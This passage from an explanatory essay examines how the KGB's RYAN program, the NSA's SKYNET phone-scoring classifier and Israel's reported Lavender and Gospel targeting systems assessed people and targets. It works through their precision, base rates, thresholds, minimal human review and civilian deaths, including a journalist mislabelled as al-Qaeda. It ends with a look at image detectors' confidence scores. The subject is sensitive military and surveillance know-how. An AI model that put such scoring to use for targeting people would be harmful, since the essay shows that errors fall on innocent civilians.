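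The case for a near-war depends heavily on Gordievsky, who remembered an urgent telegram from Moscow on 8 or 9 November that nobody has found in the archives. But the denials have weaknesses too, since many come from interviews that former officials gave years later, when they had reason to portray themselves as having been calm, and the KGB's archives remain largely closed. Kaplan (2021), in *Apocalypse Averted*, takes American documents released that year as proof that the two countries came closer to nuclear war than historians had known. Miles had already objected to this kind of evidence, because what American officials believed about Soviet fears does not establish what Soviet leaders feared.

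Miles has the stronger case about the exercise itself, but the two accounts of the wider fear are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. Soviet leaders could have believed that the risk of a first strike was growing over the years, and shortened their submarines' launch times in response, without expecting an attack that week in November.

The board and Miles disagree more sharply about the computer. The board describes a working model that had produced scores since 1979, whereas Miles describes a research project whose designers were still arguing over what data to include. In October 1983 the head of KGB foreign intelligence told the Stasi that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". The board and Miles may be describing partly different software, because the board's model scored national strength while the project in Miles's documents was meant to analyse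 signs of an imminent attack. If so, his evidence shows that the project was unfinished in 1983 but has little bearing on the board's model.

If the board is right about the fear, the scores probably strengthened it rather than caused it. The board traced Soviet alarm to worsening relations with Washington and to new American weapons. It suspected that a number presented as scientific would have impressed the top leaders, almost all of whom had trained as engineers, but admitted that the model's influence on the Politburo was "not clear".

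Miles argues that the computer hardly mattered in 1983 because the people around it did not trust it. Markus Wolf, who ran the Stasi's foreign intelligence, called RYAN a "burdensome waste of time". A senior party official pointed out that American warning computers had mistaken geese for missiles. When a Soviet satellite system reported a mass launch of American missiles that September, the officer on duty dismissed the alarm and the General Staff accepted his judgment at once. Such scepticism was a safeguard, but it depended on doubts reaching decision-makers, and the London officers left theirs out of their cables.

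American analysts, who did not use a scoring program, also struggled to judge intentions. In two 1984 intelligence estimates, they declared that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The board thought the evidence was too thin for such confidence, whether or not the conclusion was correct. It recommended that analysts set out each plausible explanation and give it two weights, one for its likelihood and one for the harm of wrongly rejecting it.

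This method would have justified the KGB in looking for signs of a first strike even if one was very unlikely, because a mistake could have had serious consequences. But the KGB would also have had to keep considering Andropov's other explanation, that Washington wanted superiority without a war, and look for evidence that would distinguish the two, whereas the indicator list covered only signs of an attack.

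By early 1985 few people in the KGB took the threat of a surprise attack seriously. When the acting head of the London station raised the RYAN requirement with a senior friend in Moscow that January, the friend replied with a Russian expletive. Yet RYAN still ranked third among the KGB's collection priorities in 1989, and the service ended it only in late 1991, about a month before the Soviet Union collapsed.

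## SKYNET and the search for couriers in Pakistan

In 2012 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, was trying to find the couriers who carried messages for al-Qaeda's senior leaders in Pakistan. Whether a man carries messages is a more definite question than whether a government intends to attack, but couriers work in secret, and the agency had only a handful of confirmed examples. Its SKYNET programme scored tens of millions of phones by how closely their use resembled that of the known couriers' phones.

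The Intercept (2015), an American news site, revealed the programme using documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The most detailed document, the NSA's *SKYNET*, is a set of slides from June 2012 in which analysts describe an experiment and call its results preliminary. The agency has not explained how it used the programme afterwards.

### From call records to a score

The program used metadata, which records when and where a phone was used and which numbers it contacted, but not what anyone said. The analysts scanned about 55 million "selectors", identifiers such as a phone number or a SIM card, that had appeared in Pakistan and had never left Pakistan and Afghanistan. The number of selectors is not the number of people, because a person with three SIM cards could count three times, and a courier who kept changing cards would leave several short records instead of one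 long one.

A second presentation, reproduced in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), lists what the analysts looked for. They asked who had travelled from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back in the past month, and whom the traveller called on arrival. They also looked for people who only received calls, often changed their handset or SIM card, often switched their phone off, took overnight trips or visited airports. The 2012 experiment turned such behaviour into 80 numerical features. One was the number of different phone masts a phone had used, because the known couriers travelled more than the typical user.

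The analysts then trained a random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions learned from a random part of the examples. The share of trees that classify a phone as a courier's can serve as that phone's score.

### A test with seven phones

The analysts had seven confirmed courier phones. For each one, they trained the program on the other six and on phones drawn at random from Pakistan, then checked how highly it scored the phone they had left out. They assumed that none of the random phones belonged to a courier.

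The analysts' first detector averaged the features of the known couriers' phones and ranked every other phone by its distance from that average. When they set the threshold to find half of the couriers, it wrongly flagged 20% of the random phones. The random forest, also set to find half of the couriers, wrongly flagged 0.18%, and 0.008% after the analysts added more training examples.

Setting phones aside for testing is sound practice, because a program can memorise the cases it trains on. Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group quoted in Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, warned that a test on the training records would be worthless. The NSA avoided that mistake with the couriers, but its slides do not make clear whether the 100,000 random phones used for training were also used for testing. If they were, the reported false positive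 rates are too low.

Seven phones are too few to measure recall. A recall of 50% means that the program found three or four of them. If it found four out of seven randomly chosen couriers, the 95% confidence interval for its true recall would run from 18% to 90%. But these seven were not randomly chosen. They belonged to couriers whom American intelligence had identified, and more careful couriers may use their phones differently or not at all. If two of the phones belonged to one man, the test was even easier, because training on one would help the program find the other.

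Treating all the random phones as innocent should distort the results only slightly. If 1,000 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers, a sample of 100,000 would contain about two. At a false positive rate of 0.18%, the program flags 180 phones in the sample, so two couriers would barely change the result. At 0.008%, it flags eight, and one or two of those could be real couriers, which would make the program look slightly worse than it is. The small size of that count is a bigger weakness. Even if every label is right, the 95% interval around eight runs from about three to sixteen per 100,000.

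The program's accuracy also depended on the choice of random phones. In early experiments, the analysts found a threshold at which it missed 10–20% of couriers and wrongly flagged the same share of other phones. They noted that it did much worse when the random phones were limited to those seen in Pakistan but never outside the region, which were the phones they wanted to search.

The improvement to 0.008% also came from weaker labels. To get more examples, the analysts searched the agency's intelligence reports for the word "courier", collected the mobile numbers from the matching reports and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. A number can appear in such a report without belonging to a courier. By filtering for travel, the analysts selected for the behaviour the program was supposed to discover.

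The extra examples made the program worse on another measure, mean reciprocal rank, which fell from about 1/10 to 1/14. This is the average of one divided by each hidden courier's place in the ranking, so a courier in second place counts as 1/2. The average would be about 1/10 if one of the seven couriers came second, another came fifth and the other five were ranked thousands of places lower, so even the better figure doesn't mean that couriers typically came tenth.

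The analysts also ran the program on all 55 million phones and looked at the 500 with the highest scores. The NSA was already monitoring 21 of them, whereas a random list of 500 would have included an average of 0.64 monitored phones. The analysts took this as a sign that they were on the right track, and the program seems to have picked out phones that interested the NSA. But an average of 0.64 in 500 implies that the NSA was monitoring about 70,000 phones in Pakistan, and few of those can have belonged to couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders. The Intercept found alleged members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban on the visible part of the list, along with members of Pakistan's own spy agency and one person described only as "Sikh Extremist".

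This check could also become circular. The analysts reported many high-scoring phones that the agency was not yet monitoring. If the agency started monitoring them, even if none belonged to a courier, more of the high-scoring phones in the next run would be monitored ones.

### What the rates mean for 55 million phones

To calculate precision from these rates, we need the number of phones that belonged to couriers, which the slides do not include. Suppose there were 1,000 and the program found half of them. With a false positive rate of 0.18%, it would also flag about 99,000 other phones. Only 500 of the roughly 99,500 flags would be correct, a precision of about 0.5%. With a rate of 0.008%, it would flag about 4,400 other phones, and precision would be about 10%.

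The result depends heavily on the assumed number of courier phones:

| Courier phones among 55 million (assumed) | Precision at a false positive rate of 0.18% | Precision at a false positive rate of 0.008% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 4.8% | 53% |

Half of the flags would be correct only if there were about 8,800 courier phones at the lower false positive rate, or 197,000 at the higher one. Leaders in hiding presumably trusted far fewer people with their messages, so 1,000 is probably a generous assumption.

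The small test adds more uncertainty. If we still assume 1,000 couriers and take the extreme ends of the two confidence intervals, precision at the lower false positive rate could be anywhere from 2% to 32%.

These figures apply only if the agency flagged every phone above the threshold. The slides don't show that it drew up a list of 99,000 phones, and the analysts concentrated on the top 500. A stricter threshold would probably give higher precision, but it would miss more than half of the couriers.

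As in the invented city, even a list that is mostly wrong could narrow an investigator's search. In the example, a randomly chosen phone has one chance in 55,000 of belonging to a courier, and a flagged phone has about one chance in ten. At an hour per phone, two or three analysts could check the 4,900 flagged phones in a year. The longer list would take about fifty analysts, who would find one courier for every 200 phones they checked.

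### Ahmad Zaidan

The analysts illustrated their results with the phone that scored highest among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore. They thought it probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. Their slide shows his photograph and terrorism watch-list number, and labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who works for Al Jazeera.

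Zaidan denied belonging to either group. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden in person several times, and al-Qaeda had passed him taped messages for broadcast. Peter Bergen, a CNN analyst who had also interviewed bin Laden, called Zaidan a first-class journalist and pointed out that his kind of access would make any reporter look suspicious. The Committee to Protect Journalists made a similar point, adding that journalists in Pakistan routinely interview militants (CPJ, 2015).

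The claim that Zaidan belonged to al-Qaeda probably did not come from SKYNET, because his watch-list number suggests that the government already had a file on him. The slides contain no other evidence against him, but the NSA declined to explain the listing, so outsiders can't rule out that the government had some. If officials had listed him because of his contacts with militants, the file and the phone score were based on the same evidence.

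Letters that American forces took from bin Laden's house after his death support Zaidan's account. In May 2010, bin Laden worried that someone might be monitoring journalists without their knowledge, "especially Ahmad Zaydan of Al Jazeera", and might hide a tracking chip in their belongings before a meeting. In August, he told his deputies to collect Zaidan's questions for a documentary and warned them not to get involved in how Zaidan ran it. He apparently saw Zaidan as an outsider who could unwittingly lead the Americans to him.

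So Zaidan's phone may have been an excellent lead even if the label on his slide was false. The program measured travel and patterns of phone use, and it could have recorded his movements correctly. A reporter who covers al-Qaeda has to travel where its members are and talk to people who know them, so his records can resemble a courier's. More complete phone records would not have solved this, and might have made him look even more like a courier. The slide already gave his job, which best explained the pattern, but the analysts still labelled him a member of al-Qaeda.

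### A lead or a target

A lead is a reason to investigate someone further, whereas a target is someone an armed force proposes to strike. Striking everyone on a list where nine names in ten are wrong would be indefensible. Investigators can drop a mistaken lead, but leads can also do harm. Zaidan argued that surveillance of journalists interferes with their freedom to contact sources, and someone the agency wrongly monitors may never find out.

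In 2016 the technology site Ars Technica criticised the programme's statistics, and commentators argued over whether its errors might have killed thousands of innocent people. SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?* was sceptical. Ball told the magazine that random forests are a good method, but that the NSA's training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and its validation was inadequate. Jim Treinen, an executive at a security company, agreed that such a small training set could make the results look too good. His informed guess about the agency's practice was that the program probably only advised human analysts, who made the final decisions, "or at least I would hope so".

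The slides describe a search for people to monitor. The second presentation includes a "human in the loop" to evaluate and prioritise the travel reports. Popular Science noted that US drone strikes had killed 3,994 people in Pakistan since 2004, far fewer than the 99,000 false positives implied by the higher rate, so the government was evidently not treating every flagged person as a target. The strikes also began eight years before the experiment, so its errors can't explain the earlier deaths.

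There were still reasons to worry. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata." An investigation by The Intercept, quoted in Statewatch's *USA*, reported that the NSA relied mainly on electronic surveillance, rather than human sources, to locate people for drone strikes. Locating a man already on a target list is a different task from deciding who belongs on it, but one can influence the other. If a high score led the agency to monitor a phone, an officer might later have taken the surveillance itself as evidence against the phone's owner. The slides don't show whether this happened.

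The available evidence does not support the claim that SKYNET's errors killed thousands, though it doesn't rule out that they contributed to some deaths. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, writing in the Los Angeles Review of Books, cites a count by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism of 3,341 people killed by air strikes in Pakistan from 2004 through 2015. The bureau identified 52 of them, or 1.6%, as high-value targets and 724 as children or other civilians. The remaining 2,565 fell into neither group. The 1.6% doesn't measure the precision of the targeting, because many of the others may have been ordinary fighters, and the count doesn't show how they were selected. Suchman argues that a weapon can hit its designated target accurately even if the wrong person was designated.

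Four years before the experiment, *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), a report by a US National Research Council committee of scientists and other experts, concluded that identifying terrorists automatically through data mining was neither feasible nor a desirable goal. Data mining could help investigators decide where to look, but officials should never arrest or search anyone, or deny them rights, solely on the basis of its results. A lethal strike would need at least as much additional evidence as an arrest.

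The National Research Council committee compared the problem with baggage screening. An inspector can open a suspicious bag to check it for a weapon, and can also open a random sample of the bags that the machine passed. Thousands of travellers pack forbidden items, so the machine has many examples to learn from. The committee knew of no comparable data set that correctly labelled both terrorists and other people. It suggested estimating false positives by investigating a sample of the people flagged, although this would be expensive. It considered false negatives much harder to measure.

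The committee thought that searching for patterns known from earlier plots could help, but that searching for unusual behaviour in general would mostly turn up innocent people, because ordinary people often do unusual things. SKYNET was closer to the first kind of search, since it started from real couriers. But seven phones were too few to establish which parts of the pattern distinguished couriers from other frequent travellers.

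Ted Senator, a data-mining specialist, had a good answer to the complaint about false positives. His *On the Efficacy of Data Mining for Security Applications* (2009) points out that the arithmetic assumes a single classifier, whereas real security systems screen people in several stages. An independent second check as reliable as the agent's in the invented city would reduce the 4,900 flags in the example to 494, of which 450 would be correct, a precision of 91%. Applied to the longer list, it would leave 1,440 flags and a precision of 31%.

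But Senator wanted the first stage to miss as few real cases as possible, since later stages can only rule people out. SKYNET's published rates apply when it misses half of the real cases. Senator also conceded that, with so few examples to learn from, predictive data mining was unlikely to be useful as the first step in mass screening. He thought starting from a known suspect and following his connections often worked better. According to The Intercept, phone records helped the CIA do this when it found bin Laden's hiding place by tracking one of his couriers.

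The NSA's follow-up checks relied on phone records, as the score did. In the agency's second presentation, analysts checked a suspicious phone by using these records to look for regular meeting places, travelling companions, shared contacts and shared handsets. A journalist who regularly met militants could look suspicious on every check. To learn why he met them, the analysts would have needed other evidence, such as his published reports or the account of someone who knew him.

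## Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

The SKYNET slides don't show whether a high score ever led to a strike. But Israeli intelligence officers have said that software scored almost the whole population of Gaza, and that its results became bombing targets after a few seconds of review. The Israeli military denies this.

On 7 October 2023, militants led by Hamas, the Islamist movement that governed the Gaza Strip, killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted 240. Israel responded with an air campaign in Gaza, home to about 2.3 million people. By mid-December it had struck more than 22,000 targets, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

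There are two main accounts of the software. For *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and spoke anonymously. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) published the other account that June and last updated it in October 2026. It confirms that two of the tools exist but disputes what they do. Neither account includes the software, its training data or its test records.

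### Three tools

The officers said Lavender analyses surveillance data on most residents of Gaza and gives nearly every one of them a rating from 1 to 100, based on how likely they are to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of a smaller group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Anyone with a high enough rating becomes a potential target. Four of the officers said Lavender had marked some 37,000 people at its peak.

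The IDF calls Lavender a "general-purpose database" that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups. It says Lavender is not a list of confirmed operatives that the IDF may attack. In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF went further and denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one.

The two accounts are closer on the Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, which proposes buildings and other physical objects. The IDF agrees that the system combines large datasets and suggests objects that may have a military connection, and says it first used the system in an operation in 2021. A 2026 article in the journal *Big Data & Society*, based partly on interviews with Israeli reserve officers, adds that the system looks for objects resembling targets the army has approved before. Analysts see a queue in which one object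 might have a probability of 80% and another 30%. Approval doesn't prove that a target was military, so if the army once approved an ordinary house by mistake, similar houses may score higher.

*Israel's Targeting AI*, an early commentary from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, cast doubt on whether commanders would trust a system that reportedly gave no reasons for its choices. The IDF now says analysts examine the sources behind each of the Gospel's suggestions.

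The third tool, "Where's Daddy?", is one of several programs that track marked people and alert an officer when one enters his family's home. The officer then marks the house for bombing. This description comes only from Abraham's sources, and the IDF's account of its data tools does not mention the program.

### Learning from a list of known militants

In 2023, before the war, the commander of the data science and AI centre of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described this kind of software in a public talk at Tel Aviv University. The colonel, introduced only as Yoav, said the system could find "dangerous people" when given a list of people already incriminated. According to Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*, he said it did in seconds what had once taken hundreds of investigators several weeks. The unit's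 AI tools had helped produce 200 new targets during the fighting of May 2021, and the unit had updated the system about 150 times during that operation. After so many updates, a test done at the start would have been weak evidence of how well the final version worked.

The colonel did not call his system Lavender, and it may have been a different one. But his slides, which Abraham obtained, show software that learns the features of known operatives and rates other Palestinians by how closely they resemble those operatives. Such a rating predicts whether someone is a militant, so the talk is hard to reconcile with what the IDF told the Guardian. The IDF also says its tools produce only intelligence that an analyst could have found without them. Even if every record already existed, a rating that combines them is a new claim about whether a person is a militant.

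An army that trains such a system has confirmed examples of only one kind. It can list known militants, but it has no comparable list of confirmed civilians. Everyone else is unlabelled, a mixture of civilians and undiscovered militants. The program can still learn to tell the listed people from the rest. Suppose that the army knows a share c of all militants, and that the ones it knows are a random sample. For a resident with the records x,

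P(on the list | x) = c × P(militant | x)

Since c is the same for everyone, the program will rank people correctly. But the army can't convert its output into the probability that someone is a militant unless it can estimate c. If the list includes one militant in five, a resident with an 80% chance of being a militant has only a 16% chance of being on it. The army therefore can't interpret a rating of 80 out of 100 until someone has checked what share of the people with that rating are militants.

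The formula also fails if the known militants are not a random sample, and in Gaza they probably were not. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war and did not know who they were. If so, the known militants were mainly senior or conspicuous, and the army was using their habits to look for junior men, who may have behaved quite differently.

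The commander of Unit 8200 had recommended such a "target machine" in a book published under initials in 2021. His examples of incriminating features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. The book does not mention Lavender, so Lavender may not use these features. If it does, the war made two of them much less informative. One of Abraham's sources pointed out that people in Gaza change phones all the time in wartime, because they lose them or give them to relatives. By April 2024 almost the whole population had also fled their homes because of the bombing, so a new address no longer suggested that someone was a militant.

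### Who counted as Hamas

Hamas had a military wing but also ran a government that employed police officers and rescue workers. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers. He objected that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely.

If the program learns from a wrong label of this kind that a rescue worker's pattern of calls is typical of an operative, it will also give higher ratings to other people with similar patterns, whether or not they work for the government. Abraham's sources said Lavender flagged police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a name and nickname with an operative, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one.

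The threshold was just as flexible. Colonel Yoav said in his talk that his staff ranked the results and decided where to set the threshold. B. said that on days when the army ran out of people with sufficiently high ratings, "we attacked at a lower threshold", because superiors kept demanding more targets. At times the looser definition included civil defence workers and police officers whom B. did not consider a danger to soldiers.

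When an army lowers the threshold, the names it adds are usually less reliable than the ones it already had. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of the first 20,000 names are correct, and that a lower threshold adds 17,000 names of which 70% are correct. The first group has 2,000 wrong names and the second has 5,100, so 7,100 of the 37,000 names are wrong. The error rate has risen from 10% to 19% with the same software.

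### Where the 10% error figure comes from

According to Abraham's sources, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had flagged and judged the system 90% accurate. The sources also said that about two weeks into the war the army allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists of junior militants wholesale. Because the staff sampled only flagged people, the 90% figure is an estimate of precision, meaning that about one flag in ten was wrong.

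A random sample of the flags is a sound way to estimate precision, and several hundred is enough to keep chance errors small. If the staff checked 300 people and found 270 correct, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 86% to 93%. A list of 37,000 would then contain roughly 2,600 to 5,100 wrong names.

A bigger uncertainty is what the staff compared the names with. Abraham's sources said only that the staff checked "manually". The staff could hardly have visited the people, so they probably used intelligence files. If those files relied on the same phone records as Lavender, and a militant had given his phone to his brother, the person checking could have made the same mistake as the program. B. said that phones passed on in this way caused most of Lavender's mistakes. Some of these mistakes were evidently discovered, but that does not show how many were missed.

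People have also taken the figure to mean something different from what the staff reportedly measured. Abraham first describes the 90% as accuracy in identifying "affiliation with Hamas", then concludes that the other 10% did not belong to its military wing. A traffic policeman could be affiliated with Hamas without being a fighter. If 900 of 1,000 flagged people had some affiliation, but 100 of them were police or rescue workers, only 80% of those flagged would be fighters. And if the army lowered the threshold after the check, the result no longer applied to the longer list.

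Even if the 10% figure is right, the error rate depends on whether the mistakes are divided by the number of people marked or by the number of residents who were not militants. Suppose that 3,700 of the 37,000 marked people were not militants. Nearly all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents were not militants, so the false positive rate was only about 0.16%. A resident with no ties to the armed groups had about one chance in 600 of being marked, but an officer approving a strike on a marked person had one chance in ten of being wrong. The 0.16% also overstates the program's accuracy, because the population includes small children, whom any program could rule out. If a quarter of the residents were men of fighting age, and all the mistakes fell on them, the rate among those who were not militants would be about 0.7%.

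That 0.16% is close to the higher of SKYNET's two false positive rates, 0.18%. At 0.18%, SKYNET's precision was about 0.5% if 1,000 of Pakistan's 55 million phones belonged to couriers. The difference between that precision and 90% in Gaza comes almost entirely from the base rate. If 2% of Gaza's residents were militants, a program with SKYNET's 50% recall and 0.18% false positive rate would have had a precision of 85% there. So a precision of 90% in Gaza is mathematically plausible even without exceptional software.

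The sample contained only flagged people, so it could not measure recall.

### Twenty seconds for a name

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each junior target and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". He checked only that the target was a man, which he could usually tell from a recording of the target's voice. The army assumed that the armed wings had no women, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. This check could not catch a civilian man who was listed by mistake.

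At that speed, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five weeks of work. At an hour per name, the review would take more than 18 years. Before the war, the army had allowed strikes on people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. It listed a few dozen of them, and officers had to cross-check the evidence for each one. After 7 October, it decided to allow such strikes on any member of Hamas's military wing, whatever his rank. No workforce could have checked tens of thousands of men that carefully in a few weeks. One of the officers defended the shortcut, saying that a junior militant was not worth the time and that the army had to live with the mistakes.

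The IDF denies that the reviews worked this way. It says its standing procedures require a trained analyst to examine each proposed target independently, an authorised intelligence officer to approve it and an operational commander to decide on the strike. Under those procedures, an entry in Lavender or a suggestion from the Gospel cannot be the sole basis for identifying a target.

Most of this reply is about what the rules require, while the officers were describing what they did. Both accounts could be true if units broke the rules or did the minimum to satisfy them. Someone who listens to a voice for 20 seconds has, in a formal sense, examined the target. Records of individual reviews would settle the matter, but the IDF's published account includes none.

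The testimony also has weaknesses. Six officers cannot have seen every targeting room, and they disagree about the timing. One of them, E., told +972 Magazine that the army bombed junior militants on a large scale only in the first week or two of the war, and stopped mainly to save munitions. Others said the army did not approve general use of Lavender until about two weeks in, and added everyone Lavender had marked to the tracking programs some weeks later. If E. is right, much of the heaviest bombing of junior militants may have come before the blanket approval, so it is unclear how many people the army killed because Lavender had marked them. One officer spoke of "thousands", far fewer than the 37,000 on the list.

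The reserve officers in the *Big Data & Society* article described more demanding reviews. Analysts had to defend a target before a more senior colleague, with a legal adviser in the room. Many analysts distrusted the software, and developers won them over by showing the name of a respected colleague who had already looked at the target. The article also mentions a report that officers stopped a program from treating a list of school exam candidates as militants, which could have marked 1,000 teenagers. In another incident, someone caught a false, incriminating machine translation only by chance. Perhaps reviewers took real care over buildings and senior commanders and almost none over junior men, as several of Abraham's sources said.

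B. also gave the best argument for relying on the machine. He said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. A reserve officer interviewed for the journal article claimed to have run a live test in which AI was right more often than intelligence officers. If so, bombing on the officers' judgment would have produced a higher share of wrong targets. Outsiders cannot check his test, and he did not describe the standard by which he judged the officers' work. But the Gaza evidence does not show that tired or vengeful officers would have made fewer mistakes on the same number of names.

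### From a name to a house

A strike can be wrong even when the name is correct. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025), a legal article that uses the reports from Gaza as its example, separates three stages. The army has to decide which groups of people it may lawfully attack, whether a particular person belongs to one of them, and where he is. The 10% figure concerns only the second stage.

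The third stage depended on tracking people to their homes. Human Rights Watch (2024) considers separately whether phone location data alone is accurate enough for such strikes. Abraham's sources said that the army sometimes bombed a house when the target was not inside, because officers had not checked in real time. They did not say how often this happened. If, for illustration, 90% of the names were correct and 90% of the men were at home, and the two kinds of error were unrelated, only 81% of the strikes would hit a house with a militant in it.

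The 10% also excludes bystanders. Two officers said that early in the war the army permitted strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for a single junior militant. B. said the limit later fell to five and then rose again. Three officers said the army used only unguided bombs against junior militants, which brought down the whole house. According to Abraham, the software that estimated how many civilians were in a house was also inaccurate. The IDF rejects much of this, saying it assesses the expected civilian harm of each strike individually, uses precision-guided munitions in a clear majority of strikes and has no policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

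One officer, A., gave the example of a house with one militant and ten civilians. Suppose the army bombs 100 such houses and kills everyone inside. With a perfect list, 100 militants and 1,000 civilians die, so 91% of the dead are civilians. If ten of the 100 marked men are civilians, 90 militants and 1,010 civilians die, and the civilian share rises to 92%. Removing all of Lavender's mistakes would therefore lower civilian deaths by only ten. Nearly all the civilian deaths in this example result from the decision to bomb men at home with their families.

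### Precise selection and mass destruction

The *Big Data & Society* article builds on the same point. It argues that an army that wanted to destroy so much needed software to tell one building from another because of its own legal procedures. Israeli air strikes require a target that intelligence links to the enemy, and lawyers help approve the target. In earlier wars, the air force ran out of targets within days or weeks. The Gospel could supply new ones fast enough to keep the bombing going. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that it produced 100 targets a day in 2021, whereas analysts working by hand had produced 50 a year. The IDF reported striking 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the 2023 war.

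Each of these targets had its own justification, such as a phone call or a visitor to a flat, and together the targets covered much of the territory. The article concludes that software free of errors and bias could have led to the same destruction, because it made lawful-looking targets so much easier to produce.

This also explains how the Gospel could reduce civilian casualties per strike, consistent with the Israeli claim reported by OPB, even if total casualties rose. Suppose, using invented numbers, that software halves the share of strikes on wrong targets from 20% to 10% but lets the air force carry out 10,000 strikes instead of 1,000. Wrong strikes would rise from 200 to 1,000. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, written almost nine months into the war, likewise judged that the army had used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

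It is harder to say how much of the destruction depended on AI, since air forces flattened cities in the Second World War without it. The article responds that Israeli pilots had grown used to legally approved targets and might have refused to bomb without them, but it concedes that nobody knows whether they would have. It also reports that half the targets in the first five days were "power targets", such as high-rise blocks, which the army could have found on any map. It accepts that political aims and anger at the massacre of 7 October did much to shape the campaign. The software probably made it easier to keep up the pace of bombing within the army's rules, but it was commanders and politicians who wanted that pace.

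### Counting dead militants

In August 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian published figures from a classified Israeli intelligence database that lists members of the two armed groups by name. According to +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, the database contained 47,653 names in May 2025. Intelligence sources said the names came from the groups' own internal documents, which the army had acquired. The reporters could not verify these documents. The army recorded 7,330 of the people listed as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, 8,900 in all.

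Gaza's Health Ministry had counted 53,000 deaths by then. Dividing 8,900 by 53,000 gives 17%, so the reporters concluded that at least 83% of the dead were civilians. Counting only the fighters whose deaths were certain raises that figure to 86%.

The subtraction counts everyone who is not on the list of dead militants as a civilian, which the reporters' own sources said was not quite right. The database leaves out dead fighters whom the army could not identify by name, and people who fought without belonging to either group. If there were 8,100 of them, making 17,000 dead fighters in all, the civilian share would fall to 68%. An error in the other direction is also likely, because studies suggest the ministry missed many deaths. With 80,000 dead and still only 8,900 militants among them, the share would be 89%. So "at least 83%" is too strong, because the true figure could be lower. But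 the ratio of one civilian per militant that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu claimed in 2024 would require 26,500 of the 53,000 dead to be militants, about three times the number in the database.

In its first statement, the army did not dispute the figures. Three weeks later it called them incorrect but gave no other figures. The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025) reports an even higher civilian share, about 94%, using data from the conflict monitor Acled. Those data cover only the offensive that began in March 2025, so they can't confirm the estimate for the whole war.

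These percentages include people killed by tanks and infantry, and bystanders whom no program had marked, so none of them is an error rate for Lavender or the Gospel.

The database is more useful as a check on the army's other counts. Israeli officials had put the number of dead militants at 13,000 in February 2024, 17,000 that August, 14,000 that October and about 20,000 in November. Sources traced some of these figures to an older tally without names, which relied largely on field commanders' own reports of how many they had killed. An intelligence source who had accompanied troops said that "people are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death". He added that, by his brigade's account, it had killed 200% of the Hamas operatives in its area. General Momyer had admitted much the same about the trucks in Laos, where the claims had at times reached twice the enemy's whole inventory.

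The list of names could also test Lavender better than the sample of several hundred. If the list comes from the armed groups' own documents, it does not depend on phone records, and the army could look up in it each of the 37,000 people Lavender marked. That would give estimates of precision and recall, although the list may include men who joined after 2023 and omit informal fighters. The reporters could not make the comparison because they had obtained only the totals, without the names.

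## Image recognition against camouflage, decoys and altered images

The results of programs that look for military equipment in images are easier to check than Lavender's ratings of people. But an enemy can change what the camera records by throwing branches over a tank, leaving a wooden copy of it in a field or covering the tank with a pattern designed to mislead software.

### From pixels to a confidence score

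A digital image is a grid of numbers that record the colour and brightness of each point, or pixel. A detector passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to combinations of them, such as a row of wheels or a gun barrel. The last layers place boxes around possible objects and give each box a raw score for every class the developers defined. Developers train the detector on images in which people have marked the objects. An algorithm adjusts the weights in the arithmetic until the detector's boxes and labels mostly match the marked ones.

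Many classifiers then turn the raw scores, z, into confidences that add up to 100%:

confidence in class i = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

If a classifier's only classes are tank, truck and car, raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 give a confidence of about 94% that the object is a tank. A combine harvester on tracks, with a long pipe for unloading grain, belongs to none of these classes, but the formula still divides 100% among them. If the harvester's tracks and pipe produce the same raw scores as a tank's tracks and gun, the confidence that it is a tank is again about 94%. The formula compares the classes with one another and doesn't measure how closely the image resembles the training data.

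The thesis *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats confidence scores as rough estimates that may not match the real probabilities. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors used outside their original setting, a detector may give high scores to wrong detections or low scores to correct ones, and the mismatch can vary with the class and size of the object. Developers can correct the scores if they have labelled images from the new setting, but in a war, labelling those images means establishing what the objects on enemy territory really are.

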